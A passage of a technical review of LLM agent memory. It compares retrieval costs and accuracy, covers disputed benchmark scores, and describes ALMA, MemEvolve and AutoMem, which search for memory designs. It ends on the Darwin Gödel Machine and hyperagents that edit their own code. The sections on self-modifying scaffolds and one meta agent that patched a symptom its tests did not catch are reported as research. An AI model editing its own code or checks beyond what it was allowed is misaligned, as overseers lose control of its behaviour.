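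With retrieval, the delay also grows little as the history gets longer. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) tested MemGAS, a retrieval method, with GPT-4o-mini on both versions of LongMemEval. On the smaller version, MemGAS used 8,829 tokens per question, and the model took 0.94 seconds to write an answer. On the larger version, whose histories are about 13 times as long, the figures were 8,852 tokens and 1.48 seconds, but the score fell from 60.2 to 45.4 out of 100.

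The search itself can take very little time. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) measured 78 milliseconds for a system called LightMem, but found much longer delays in systems that first use a language model to interpret the question.

Retrieval can also be more accurate than reading the full history. According to penfieldlabs, the company Mastra scored 84.2% on LongMemEval using GPT-4o with its own memory system, compared with 60.2% when GPT-4o read the full history. Microsoft says its system Memora beats full-history reading on LoCoMo and LongMemEval while using up to 98% fewer tokens. Both results come from the systems' developers. Mastra's large gain is consistent with Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4o was poor at using long histories.

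### Letting the agent search files

The history can also stay in an ordinary file that the agent searches. Peng compared this with other methods on one LoCoMo conversation with 152 questions, using three models. The conversation included shared photos, and only the file-searching agents could read the photo captions, so the table gives accuracy on the 88 questions that didn't depend on photos. The last column is the cost of all 152 questions with Claude Opus 5.5, including building the store.

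| Method | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | Cost with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 81 | 93 | 99 | $18 |
| BM25 keyword search | 83 | 84 | 94 | $2 |
| Mem0 | 84 | 86 | 99 | $37 |
| Zep (open-source version) | 50 | 50 | 94 | $7 |
| Pi, searching a file | 69 | 94 | 100 | $7 |
| Codex, searching a file | 33 | 91 | 99 | $25 |
| Claude Code, searching a file | 38 | 92 | 99 | $28 |

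With Opus, the coding agent Pi read about 10,000 tokens per question, compared with 28,900 for the full history. It matched the accuracy of reading the full history for less than half the price. Codex and Claude Code cost more than reading the full history, so searching a file is not always cheaper. BM25 was the cheapest method and lost only about five points of accuracy.

Peng calls designed memory "a costly patch for a weak model". Mem0 did best with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three models, and gave no advantage over the full history with the other two. But the study is small. It ran each combination only once, a single question changes a score by more than a percentage point, and it didn't measure delay. It also used a conversation short enough to fit in every model's context window.

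Peng also let each model answer from stores that the others had written. With Zep, Opus answered 87% of the questions from the store it had written itself, but only 45% from the one GPT-4o-mini had written, close to GPT-4o-mini's own 43%. An agent that searches the original file isn't limited by what the model that wrote the store left out.

Weak models may need more guidance to search files. Claude Code with GPT-4o-mini almost never opened the file and usually guessed from the question alone. In Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), an agent with the same model scored 74.0% on all of LoCoMo, above the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its graph version. Letta, the company founded by MemGPT's developers, required its agent to begin with a search and let it search the files by embedding as well, rather than with grep alone.

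Searching takes time because each search requires another call to the model. In the records examined by *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), finding files accounted for about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their cost. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns when the files had readable names and were in one folder, but 7 to 16 when the files had random names and were in nested folders. In one case, GrepMem, the grep-based memory described earlier, needed about 19 searches per task. Yang and colleagues report that in that case it used 2.3 times as many tokens as SUPO, a summary-based method, for a small gain in accuracy.

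Well-organised files make searching more efficient but don't clearly improve the answers. *Librarian Agents* (2026) tested agents on 435 questions about document collections. Moving all the files into one folder raised the tokens used to find the right file from 3,635 to 5,497 per question, while accuracy went from 55.9% to 57.7%, within the margin of error. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) found that organisation roughly halved the resources needed for retrieval in large collections, again without improving answers. As the stores grew, only the strongest model kept them organised.

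### What 100 questions cost

Suppose an agent has a 500,000-token history and answers 100 questions about it. It can read the whole history each time, or it can retrieve 4,000 tokens per question from a store that a model wrote in advance. The 4,000 figure is between the about 6,900 tokens per question that Mem0 reports for itself and the about 1,600 it reports for Zep on LongMemEval.

The prices below follow from Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's calculations for GPT-5-mini:

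- New input costs $0.25 per million tokens.
- Each answer costs $0.0011 to generate.
- Writing the store costs $0.21 once, using the cheaper GPT-5-nano.
- Input that the provider has recently processed costs a tenth of the normal price. This discount, called prompt caching, applies when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one.

Without caching, each question about the full history costs $0.125 for input and $0.0011 for output. With caching, the input for every question after the first costs $0.0125. With retrieval, the input costs $0.001.

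| Method | Input tokens for 100 questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | 50 million | $12.61 |
| Full history, cached after the first question | 50 million | $1.47 |
| Retrieval | 0.4 million | $0.42 |

Caching reduces retrieval's advantage from about 30 times to 3.5 times. With caching, retrieval becomes cheaper at the ninth question instead of the second.

The discount only applies while the provider keeps the text in its cache. If the user asks all 100 questions in one afternoon, most will probably be discounted. If she asks one a day, each may cost the full price. If half the questions are discounted, the total is about $7.

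The result also depends on which model writes the store. If that model cost five times as much, retrieval would cost $1.28 in total, not much less than the cached history. In Peng's experiment, Opus both wrote Mem0's store and answered the questions. Writing the store cost $25.88, and it would have taken 596 questions for Mem0 to become cheaper than reading the conversation.

None of these totals accounts for wrong answers. On LongMemEval's shorter histories, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 33 percentage points lower with Mem0 than with the full text. Saving about a dollar is worth this loss of accuracy for an assistant that recommends restaurants, but probably not for one that has to remember an allergy.

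### Disputed scores

Many published scores come from companies testing their own products against their competitors'. Mem0's 2025 paper gave Zep 66.0% on LoCoMo. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's software incorrectly by treating both speakers as the same kind of user and putting dates in the message text instead of the field meant for them. Zep also said that Mem0 had run searches one after another, which made Zep look slower.

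Zep's own first figure was also wrong. According to Atlan, Zep originally claimed 84%, but Mem0 said the correct figure was 58.4% because Zep had mishandled a category of trick questions that both companies meant to leave out. Zep then admitted a calculation error and revised its score to 75.1%. In Peng's small test, the open-source version of Zep scored from 43% to 87% on all 152 questions, depending on the model.

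Letta, whose team created MemGPT, objected to the score that Mem0 had published for MemGPT. The team couldn't work out how Mem0 had loaded the LoCoMo conversations into MemGPT. Letta says Mem0 didn't respond to requests for an explanation.

A weak comparison can also make a product look better than it is. Mem0's paper reported the best results among memory systems, but as Zep pointed out, the paper's own table showed that reading the whole conversation worked better. A later comparison page from Mem0 lists its April 2026 score on LongMemEval as 93.4% and Zep's score as 71.2%. Zep's score comes from GPT-4o, an older model, so the gap may partly reflect the models.

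Some of the test's reference answers are also wrong. The answer to the painting question is wrong because Melanie shared the abstract painting, while Caroline shared a drawing. When run with Opus, Pi, Codex, Claude Code and the full-history method all pointed this out, and the judge marked all four wrong. penfieldlabs found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car.

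A system that answered every question truthfully should therefore score about 93.6%. Zep's claimed 94.7% is about 1,458 correct answers, but only 1,441 questions have a correct answer key. If the audit is right, the judge must have accepted at least 17 answers to questions with faulty keys. This could happen if the judge was lenient, without any cheating by Zep.

To test the judge, penfieldlabs gave it deliberately wrong answers to every question. The judge caught about 89% of those with a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.8% of those that were on topic but left out the specifics. A memory system that finds the right conversation but not the answer could therefore score well. Penfield's later post, *Proposal*, reports that 56% of the comparisons between systems on individual LoCoMo categories were too close to distinguish from chance.

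LongMemEval's judge is more reliable, but penfieldlabs argues that its smaller version mainly tests how well a model reads a long context, since most current models can fit the whole history in context. Longer histories avoid this problem. On BEAM, the benchmark where Mem0 had trouble resolving contradictions, Mem0 reports an overall score of 64.1 on histories of one million tokens and 48.6 on histories of ten million. Mem0 says it found no published BEAM scores for Zep.

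## Can an agent redesign its own memory?

People wrote the rules of nearly every memory design described so far. A design that suits one kind of work can fail at another, as Mem0 did in the simulated kitchen. Engineers can write a new design for each kind of task, but they have to guess which details the agent will need. A language model that writes code could design the memory instead. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that had learned a new retrieval procedure. Since December 2025, several research groups have reported systems in which a language model writes or selects such procedures.

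### Two nested loops

These systems run one loop inside another. In the inner loop, an agent works through a series of tasks with one memory design. The update procedure *U* changes the store after each task, but the code of *U* and of the retrieval procedure *R* stays the same. In the outer loop, a meta agent (an agent that writes or revises another agent or part of itself) reads how the tasks went and changes the code of *U* and *R*. The inner loop then starts again.

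Suppose the store contains the note "the tests need an environment variable", but the search misses it because the bug report doesn't mention tests. The inner loop can only add more notes. The meta agent, in the outer loop, can see from the log that the note existed but never reached the prompt. It could then change *R* to also retrieve the notes on running a repository's tests for every task in that repository. Unlike the note, which helps in only one project, this change would help in others too.

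Let *D* be a memory design, consisting of *U*, *R* and the format of the store. To score it, the program starts with an empty store, fills it from a first set of tasks, and then measures the agent on *n* further tasks:

*F*(*D*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*qᵢ*; *D*, *M*)

*M* is the store that *D* built from the first set, and *s* is the agent's score on task *qᵢ* with that store. The outer loop searches for a design with a high *F*. Measuring *F* once requires a complete run of the inner loop, so testing designs takes a lot of computation.

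### How ALMA searches for a design

*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes ALMA, a system released in February 2026. Its meta agent runs on GPT-5. The agent that uses the memory runs on GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and only its memory changes during the search.

Every design must provide two functions. One updates the store after a task, and the other returns text for the prompt before a task. The meta agent can otherwise write any Python code, including code that uses a vector database (a store searched by embedding), uses a graph library or calls other language models. The search begins with one design that GPT-5 writes from an empty template, and then repeats these steps.

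1. Sample. The program picks up to five designs from an archive of all the designs so far.
2. Reflect. For each one, the meta agent reads the code, the success rate and a selection of logs from successful and failed tasks. It labels each piece of retrieved text as useful, potentially useful, irrelevant or badly formatted, and lists changes in order of priority.
3. Write. The meta agent writes a new design in code.
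4. Debug. The program tries the design on five tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to three chances to repair it.
5. Evaluate. The agent attempts one half of the learning tasks without memory, and the design builds a store from those trajectories. The program then freezes the store, and the agent attempts the other half three times with it.
6. Archive. The program saves the code, the success rate and some of the logs.

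ALMA produced 43 designs in 11 rounds of these steps. The learning set for ALFWorld, the household simulation, had 30 tasks, so each evaluation took 15 attempts without memory and 45 with it. If the program repeated the 15 attempts without memory for every design, as the published pseudocode does, the search needed about 2,600 attempts. One more success among the 45 raises a design's score by 2.2 percentage points, so luck can affect which design wins.

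The sampling rule in step 1, which ALMA adapts from a self-modifying coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine, favours designs that did well and that the program has rarely picked before. Let *f* be the success rate with a design, *f*₀ the rate without memory and *t* the number of times the program has already sampled the design. Then

*g* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(*f* − *f*₀)))

*J* = *g* − 0.5 · ln(1 + *t*)

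and the probability of picking the design is proportional to exp(*J*/0.5). The value *g* lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.5 for a design that does no better than no memory. The constant *λ* controls how quickly *g* rises with success.

Suppose design A has a *g* of 0.6 and the program has sampled it three times, while design B has a *g* of 0.5 and is new. Their *J* values are −0.09 and 0.5, so the program is about 3.3 times as likely to sample B next as A. Once it has sampled B three times as well, A is about 1.2 times as likely as B. A mediocre design therefore gets a few chances to lead to something better.

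On Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, the best design descended from several with moderate scores. The meta agent had added ways to check objects' properties and describe their positions, but these helped little until it added a way to switch strategies.

### How well ALMA's designs worked

For each benchmark, Xiong and colleagues took the design that scored best in the search and tested it on new tasks. They compared it with four designs made by people: ReasoningBank, Dynamic Cheatsheet, trajectory retrieval and G-Memory. Trajectory retrieval, the simplest, puts the single most similar past trajectory in the prompt. G-Memory links insights and key steps in a graph.

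The table gives success rates in per cent. In every column but the last, the agent used GPT-5-mini, which is stronger than the model used in the search. TextWorld is a set of text adventures scored by progress towards the goal, and MiniHack is a dungeon game.

| Memory | ALFWorld | TextWorld | Baba Is AI | MiniHack | Average | Average with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 60.5 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 41.1 | 6.1 |
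| Trajectory retrieval | 80.0 | 67.0 | 30.9 | 16.7 | 48.6 | 8.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 67.1 | 56.1 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 40.1 | 7.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 78.6 | 57.8 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 46.5 | 7.2 |
| G-Memory | 74.8 | 68.8 | 26.2 | 14.2 | 46.0 | 7.7 |
| ALMA | 87.1 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 53.9 | 12.3 |

ALMA had the highest average with both models. On ALFWorld, the GPT-5-mini agent succeeded in 183 of 210 attempts with ALMA, compared with 168 with trajectory retrieval. ALMA's designs also worked with a model that was not used in the search.

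With GPT-5-nano, the agent failed most attempts, so the average for that model is based on few successes. On ALFWorld, it succeeded in 26 of 210 attempts with ALMA and in 6 without memory. On Baba Is AI, ALMA and trajectory retrieval tied at 19.0%.

Dynamic Cheatsheet beat ALMA on Baba Is AI with GPT-5-mini, but the difference is too small to show that either design is better at the game. The percentages are consistent with 14 tasks attempted three times each, which would give Dynamic Cheatsheet 16 successes and ALMA 14.

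Trajectory retrieval was the best of the four hand-made designs on average with both models. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests of ReasoningBank, lessons had clearly beaten trajectories, but in Xiong and colleagues' tests, ReasoningBank did slightly worse than no memory with GPT-5-mini. One reason may be that Xiong and colleagues froze the store during the test and had GPT-4o-mini, an older model, write the lessons instead of the agent's backbone model. They used GPT-4o-mini for every design to keep the comparison even, but a weak writer may reduce the performance of a design that depends on well-written lessons more than that of one that copies trajectories.

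In another test, the agent filled its store on 70 ALFWorld tasks and then worked on tasks with unfamiliar objects, updating the store as it went. It succeeded on 84.1% of these later tasks with ALMA's design, more than with any hand-made design. ALMA's designs are also cheap to run. In the main test, the model calls used to build and search the stores cost $0.09 across all four benchmarks, excluding the cost of finding the designs.

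### How much of the gain came from the search?

ALMA had an advantage because it could try dozens of designs on tasks from each benchmark and keep the best, while the hand-made designs stayed as their developers had left them. An engineer with the same feedback could have adjusted trajectory retrieval, for example by adding a second trajectory or removing dead ends. The experiment therefore shows that a search can produce a better design than an existing one used without changes, but not that GPT-5 designs memory better than a person with the same information.

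People also used the prompt to tell the meta agent what to aim for. It described each benchmark and, for three of the four, listed the abilities the memory should strengthen. The ALFWorld description included questions about what the agent could do with each type of object and what it had done before with the same object or place. ALMA's designs for ALFWorld and TextWorld tended to store how objects and rooms relate to each other, while its designs for the other two games tended to focus on general strategies. Xiong and colleagues conclude that ALMA adapts its designs to the task, but some of this adaptation may come from the descriptions.

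To test the sampling rule, Xiong and colleagues ran a second search on ALFWorld that always started from the best design so far. This greedy search also tried 43 designs. With GPT-5-nano, its best design scored 11.9% and ALMA's scored 12.4%, a difference of one success in 210 attempts. With GPT-5-mini, the greedy search's best design scored 77.1% and ALMA's scored 87.1%. The greedy result was worse than plain trajectory retrieval, which reached 80.0% without any design search.

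Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence for exploring widely. However, the two searches performed almost equally with the model used for scoring, and the gap appeared only when another model used the designs. The comparison also included only one search of each kind, on one benchmark. Repeating both searches several times would show whether the sampling rule made the difference.

The meta agent was told to avoid rules for individual cases, but the code of its winning MiniHack design contains a long list of item names with simplified versions. To remove the article "a", the code deletes every "a" that comes before a space, which turns "extra healing" into "extrhealing". A later line changes "extrhealing" back, and a comment attributes such spellings to common truncations and typos. The meta agent evidently noticed the damaged names and repaired them without finding the line that caused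 the damage. Its tests measure only whether the game goes well, so they don't penalise code like this.

### MemEvolve: diagnose, then redesign

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) published a similar system, *MemEvolve*, two months before ALMA. They first rewrote twelve hand-made memory designs, including Voyager, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory, as programs with the same four parts. They call this collection EvolveLab.

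- Encode turns a trajectory into entries, such as lessons, workflows or code.
- Store puts the entries into a database, a graph or a file.
- Retrieve finds entries for the current task.
- Manage merges, prunes or reorganises entries from time to time.

Encode, store and manage make up the update procedure *U*, and retrieve is *R*. Because every design is divided into these four parts, a program can change one without changing the others. ALMA doesn't divide designs this way, so its meta agent has more freedom but less guidance on where a fault might lie.

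MemEvolve starts from one hand-made design and runs three rounds.

1. Run. Each candidate design starts with an empty store, and the agent attempts 60 tasks with it. After the first round, 20 of these are repeats from the round before, so that the results are easier to compare.
2. Select. The program records each design's success rate, cost and delay, and keeps one design.
3. Diagnose. The language model looks through the trajectories for faults in each of the four parts, such as useful entries that the search missed or lessons too vague to apply.
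4. Redesign. The model writes three new versions, changing only the code of the four parts.

In the selection step, MemEvolve ranks a design below the rest if another is at least as good on success rate, cost and delay, and better on at least one of them. It ranks the remaining designs by success rate. Because it keeps only one design per round, it always picks the one with the highest success rate, and cost and delay matter only when designs tie for the highest rate. The selection is therefore close to the greedy search that did worse in Xiong and colleagues' experiment.

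One search started from a version of the Agent-KB memory design that could not add new experience to its store. The three variants in the first round differed a lot. One split each trajectory into nine kinds of skill. The winner stored trajectories at four levels of detail and used a language model to remove irrelevant entries before they reached the prompt. By the third round, the design also turned past work into reusable tools and periodically cleaned up its store.

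A second search began with a simple store of complete trajectories. The resulting design gives the agent advice on planning at the start of a task and on using tools later. In one task, the memory suggested that the answer might be in an image on a travel website, and the agent found it there.

### MemEvolve's gains in numbers of tasks

Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested the result mainly on Flash-Searcher, an agent that answers research questions by searching the web, running on GPT-5-mini. They compared the result with seven hand-made designs from EvolveLab on three benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants, xBench-DeepSearch contains difficult search questions in Chinese, and WebWalkerQA requires finding information on websites. On GAIA, the success rate rose from 69.09% without memory to 73.33% with MemEvolve. The table gives all the rates as numbers of tasks.

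| Memory | GAIA (of 165) | xBench (of 100) | WebWalkerQA (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 69 | 121 |
| Generative Agents | 110 | 70 | 123 |
| Voyager | 115 | 68 | 125 |
| DiLu | 110 | 69 | 124 |
| ExpeL | 109 | 64 | 118 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 111 | 71 | 123 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 114 | 68 | 122 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 113 | 65 | 124 |
| MemEvolve | 121 | 74 | 127 |

MemEvolve solved seven more GAIA tasks than the agent without memory, five more on xBench and six more on WebWalkerQA. It also beat the best hand-made design on all three, but by only six, three and two tasks respectively. *MemEvolve* reports one score for each combination and doesn't measure how much the scores vary between runs.

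Five of the seven hand-made designs did worse than no memory on GAIA, and ExpeL did worse on all three benchmarks. This is less surprising given that some of the designs were meant for other uses. ExpeL was made for simpler tasks such as ALFWorld, DiLu comes from research on self-driving cars, and Mobile-Agent-E is a phone assistant. The comparison leaves out the designs that MemEvolve's searches started from, so it is unclear how much the three rounds of redesign added.

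The GAIA test may also not have been entirely new to MemEvolve. The main text describes a memory design developed only on TaskCraft, a set of synthetic questions, but according to the appendix, the designs for GAIA came from a search on 67 TaskCraft questions and GAIA's easiest tasks, Level 1. GAIA has 53 Level 1 tasks, which would bring the total to exactly 120, or three rounds of 40 new tasks. If the appendix is right, the search probably used all 53.

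This doesn't explain most of the gain, however, because only two of the seven additional successes were on Level 1, where the agent solved 44 tasks instead of 42. It went from 60 to 63 of the 86 tasks on Level 2, and from 12 to 14 of the 26 on Level 3.

The gains were larger with some models that were not used in the search. With Kimi K2, Flash-Searcher solved 118 WebWalkerQA tasks using MemEvolve and 89 without memory. With DeepSeek V3.2, it solved 112 GAIA tasks using MemEvolve and 100 without memory. But these tests did not include the hand-made designs. A model that does badly without memory may benefit from almost any reasonable design, so Voyager might have helped Kimi K2 too.

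On GAIA, each task cost about the same with MemEvolve (8.5 cents) as without memory (8.6 cents), but took 37% longer. *MemEvolve* also reports a success rate of 80.61%, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. It gives no matching figure for Flash-Searcher without memory, so this rate is weak evidence of what the memory contributed.

### AutoMem: choosing parts from a menu

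ALMA and MemEvolve have a model write new code, which can contain bugs and is hard to compare with earlier versions. *AUTOMEM* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a different Du from the one who surveyed agent memory) lets the model choose only among finished parts. Its system, AutoMem, uses MemEvolve's four-part division and offers five encoders, five stores, six retrievers and four managers. Picking one of each gives 600 combinations, some of which don't work together, and a design can also use several encoders at once.

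In each round, a language model proposes three combinations, and the agent tries them on a batch of tasks. A program then sets aside the failures that memory couldn't have prevented, such as timeouts and broken tools, and assigns each of the others to one part of the design. For example, it assigns a failure to the encoder if the agent never saved the information it needed, and to the retriever if the entry existed but the search missed it. A language model reviews these results and recommends one change.

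On xBench, for example, the agent failed 17 of 30 tasks in the second round of a search. The program attributed nine failures to irrelevant entries in the prompt and two to missing information, and excluded six because the agent had run out of budget. The model recommended a different retriever. In the next round, AutoMem tried that retriever and one alternative, leaving the other parts unchanged. The agent solved 14 tasks with the recommended retriever and 15 with the alternative, compared with 13 with the original design.

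AutoMem also keeps a ledger of lessons about memory design. After that round, it recorded that the alternative retriever had beaten the recommended one, and gave this claim, which was based on a single task, a confidence of 0.4. Later rounds can overturn these lessons. In a search on GAIA, one comparison supported a claim in round 6, but the same comparison contradicted it in round 7, and AutoMem marked the claim as refuted.

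The table compares the final designs with the best hand-made ones, using the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | No memory | Best hand-made design | AutoMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 65.0 | 67.8 (MemoryBank) | 71.5 |
| xBench | 30.0 | 45.0 (MemoryBank) | 46.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 67.6 | 68.9 (Agent-KB) | 72.5 |

On xBench, AutoMem correctly answered one more question than MemoryBank, the chatbot memory in which unused entries fade. An existing design therefore provided nearly all of AutoMem's 16-point gain over no memory. But no hand-made design came first on every benchmark, and MemoryBank did slightly worse than no memory on WebWalkerQA.

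Du and colleagues also report that AutoMem beats MemEvolve with a model they call gpt-5.1-mini, by 75.2% to 73.3% on GAIA and 79% to 74% on xBench. But apart from AutoMem's scores, the figures in this comparison match those *MemEvolve* gives for GPT-5-mini, including the delays and step counts. *MemEvolve* also lists an average cost of $0.086 per task, which appears in the newer paper as 86.0 thousand tokens. The older results therefore seem to have been copied rather than rerun, and some of AutoMem's lead could come from differences in the model or setup.

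### Does guided search beat guessing?

Du and colleagues also tested ten random combinations from the menu on GAIA. Most scored lower than using no memory, but the best scored 69.7%, higher than any of the hand-made designs they had tested with the same model. AutoMem reached 71.5% after five rounds, solving about three more tasks than the best random design. Its search used 143 million tokens, compared with 259 million for testing the ten random designs.

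The saving came partly from AutoMem's use of small batches of tasks. Random search did poorly when it also used small batches. The combination that looked best on one batch scored only 63.0% on all of GAIA, below the agent without memory.

The researchers then removed parts of AutoMem to see which ones mattered. When the model learned only that some tasks had failed, without a diagnosis, the winning design scored 64.2%. When the model had the diagnosis but no record of earlier rounds, the winning design scored 57.9%, and the model kept proposing almost the same designs in later rounds. A record of past attempts seems to help in the outer loop, much as it does in the inner one. But the version without a record also did worse than random search, which suggests that a single search can go badly by chance.

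AutoMem's final scores may include some tasks that were also used in its search. Du and colleagues describe separate tasks for searching, checking and testing, but the scores are consistent with testing on the full benchmarks. All of AutoMem's xBench scores are whole percentages, as they would be if the test used all 100 questions, and its 71.5% on GAIA matches 118 of the full 165 tasks. An accurate estimate of the gain would need tasks that the search did not use.

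### Before deployment or during it?

All three systems finish redesigning the memory before the agent starts its real work. After that, only the entries change.

| System | Changes before deployment | Can change during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | The code for updating and retrieving | Entries, if the store stays open |
| MemEvolve | The code of all four parts | Entries |
| AutoMem | The choice of parts from a menu | Entries |

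An agent with one of these designs can learn that the date helper has changed, but if its retrieval code is badly suited to a new project, it has to keep using that code until someone runs another search.

Xiong and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to redesigning the memory during deployment, but they didn't try it because of the cost. Every new design needs dozens of test attempts, and a working agent usually can't repeat its tasks. A bug, for example, needs fixing only once, so the agent gets no second attempt to show whether another design would have done better. All the searches also give each candidate an empty store or a fresh set of trajectories, whereas a deployed agent would have to keep its existing entries, in whatever format the old design had used.

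AutoMem chooses one design for a whole benchmark, even though individual questions may need different kinds of memory. As a next step, Du and colleagues suggest choosing the memory's parts separately for each task. They also describe a related system, EvolveMem, which diagnoses failures and undoes changes that make results worse. EvolveMem mainly adjusts the retrieval settings of a memory for conversations.

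### Whose memory is it?

In ALMA, a stronger model, GPT-5, designs the memory for a separate agent that runs on GPT-5-nano, so the agent does not redesign its own memory. This is practical because the cheaper model makes the thousands of attempts, while the expensive one writes a few dozen programs. People can also check the code before anyone uses it. Xiong and colleagues ran each design in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to other systems, and inspected the designs for harmful instructions.

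MemEvolve comes closer, because GPT-5-mini both answers the research questions and redesigns the memory. A model can therefore improve its own memory without help from a stronger model. But different programs do the two jobs. Flash-Searcher answers the questions and gets the new memory, while the program that diagnoses and redesigns the memory is the same in the third round as in the first.

A stricter definition would require the program that writes the new design to use it too. Only then could improvements build on each other. A better memory for playing Baba Is AI doesn't make GPT-5 better at writing memory code. If the meta agent kept its own notes on earlier designs in the memory it was improving, a better design could help it find the next one.

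None of the three systems meets this definition. Their outer loops do have memories. ALMA's archive stores designs, which the sampling rule retrieves, and AutoMem's ledger stores lessons. Both grow during the search, but people wrote the rules for using them, and the meta agent can't change those rules. Du and colleagues call AutoMem "recursive self-improvement", although the menu, the method of diagnosis and the model that proposes designs all stay the same.

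ALMA shows that a language model can write a working long-term memory from little more than a template and some database tools. In 2024, Wikipedia's article included this ability in its description of a hypothetical "seed improver", but that program would add the memory to itself. To do that, an agent needs permission to edit the scaffold it is running in and a way to recover if an edit breaks it.

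## How can memory guide changes to the rest of the agent?

An agent that edits its own scaffold needs to remember what it has already changed. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent adds a rule to run the whole test suite after every edit. It catches more bugs but starts to run out of time, so on Thursday it removes the rule. A week later it misses a bug, and the rule looks like a good idea again. If the agent had recorded why it removed the rule, it could try something else, such as running only the tests for the files it edited.

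A useful record covers at least five things. The examples are invented.

| What to record | Example | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions | The scaffold's code before and after the new rule | Restore the old code if the new code fails |
| Reasons | "I broke the invoice exports without noticing" | Check whether the change solved the problem |
| Scores | 31 of 50 tasks solved before, 28 after | Compare versions |
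| Failures | Nine tasks ran out of time | Look for the cause |
| Reversals | "I removed the rule because of the time limit" | Avoid making the same change again |

### Archives and similarity search

Systems that redesign agents usually keep such records in an archive, as ALMA does for its memory designs. The program that manages the archive chooses from it mostly by score.

Unlike the retrieval procedure *R*, sampling by score doesn't depend on the problem at hand. If the agent's tests take too long, a similarity search could find Thursday's note about the time limit. Sampling by score would return a good version of the scaffold, whether or not it relates to slow tests.

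Retrieval is RAG in the narrow sense only if it searches for content relevant to the task. An archive sampled by score is still long-term memory, but it is more useful for choosing a starting point for the next change than for finding out what went wrong with the last one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An early system of this kind was ADAS (*Automated Design of Agentic Systems*), which Hu, Lu and Clune released in 2024. A meta agent, which never changes, writes new agents in code. The program tests them and adds them to an archive that the meta agent draws on for its next design.

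In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent edits its own code instead. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, explains that the system starts with one coding agent and repeats five steps.

1. Select. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. Diagnose. A language model reads the parent's code, together with the log and test results from a task it attempted. It proposes one general improvement and words it as a GitHub issue.
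3. Modify. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough on those.
5. Archive. If the child's code works, the program adds it to the archive with its score, even if the parent scored higher.

*Hyperagents* gives a selection rule similar to the one in the original system. Each version gets a weight, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to that weight:

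*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*f* − *f*ₘ))) · 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *f* is the version's score, *f*ₘ is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working children the version already has. Suppose *f*ₘ is 0.30. A version that scores 0.34 and has three children gets a weight of 0.15. A version that scores 0.26 and has no children gets 0.40, so the program is almost three times as likely to choose the second version. As in ALMA, the program therefore sometimes chooses mediocre versions.

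The main coding test in *Hyperagents* is Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. After 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its success rate on 50 training tasks from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, most of which was new to it, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The backbone model stayed the same, so the gain came from the scaffold.

In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode, the archive determines which version becomes the parent, but the parent makes changes based on its own code and results, without reading the archive. The archive therefore serves more as a set of versions to return to than as a record to learn from, and a parent may repeat a change that has already failed in another version.

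### When the agent can change how it makes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt for step 2, and the agent can't edit it. This works for coding because an agent that gets better at fixing software also gets better at editing itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that getting better at writing poetry doesn't have this effect.

They therefore put the code that solves tasks and the code that makes changes into one program, which they call a hyperagent and which can edit all of its own code. The meta agent's initial prompt is a single sentence instructing it to modify any part of the codebase. The scaffold also gives it the location of the archive's earlier results and the number of rounds remaining. The backbone model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

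On Polyglot, this version did about as well as the original. Its success rate rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the training tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The more informative tests were outside coding. In one, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected 100 research papers. In the other, it wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's movements during training. The robot had to learn to walk during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table shows the median test scores of five runs of 100 rounds each. A perfect score on paper review is 1.

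| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| First version, before any changes | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original prompt | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent, changes always made by the first meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The full system did best on both tasks, although its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance. It also beat an existing AI paper reviewer, which scored 0.63.

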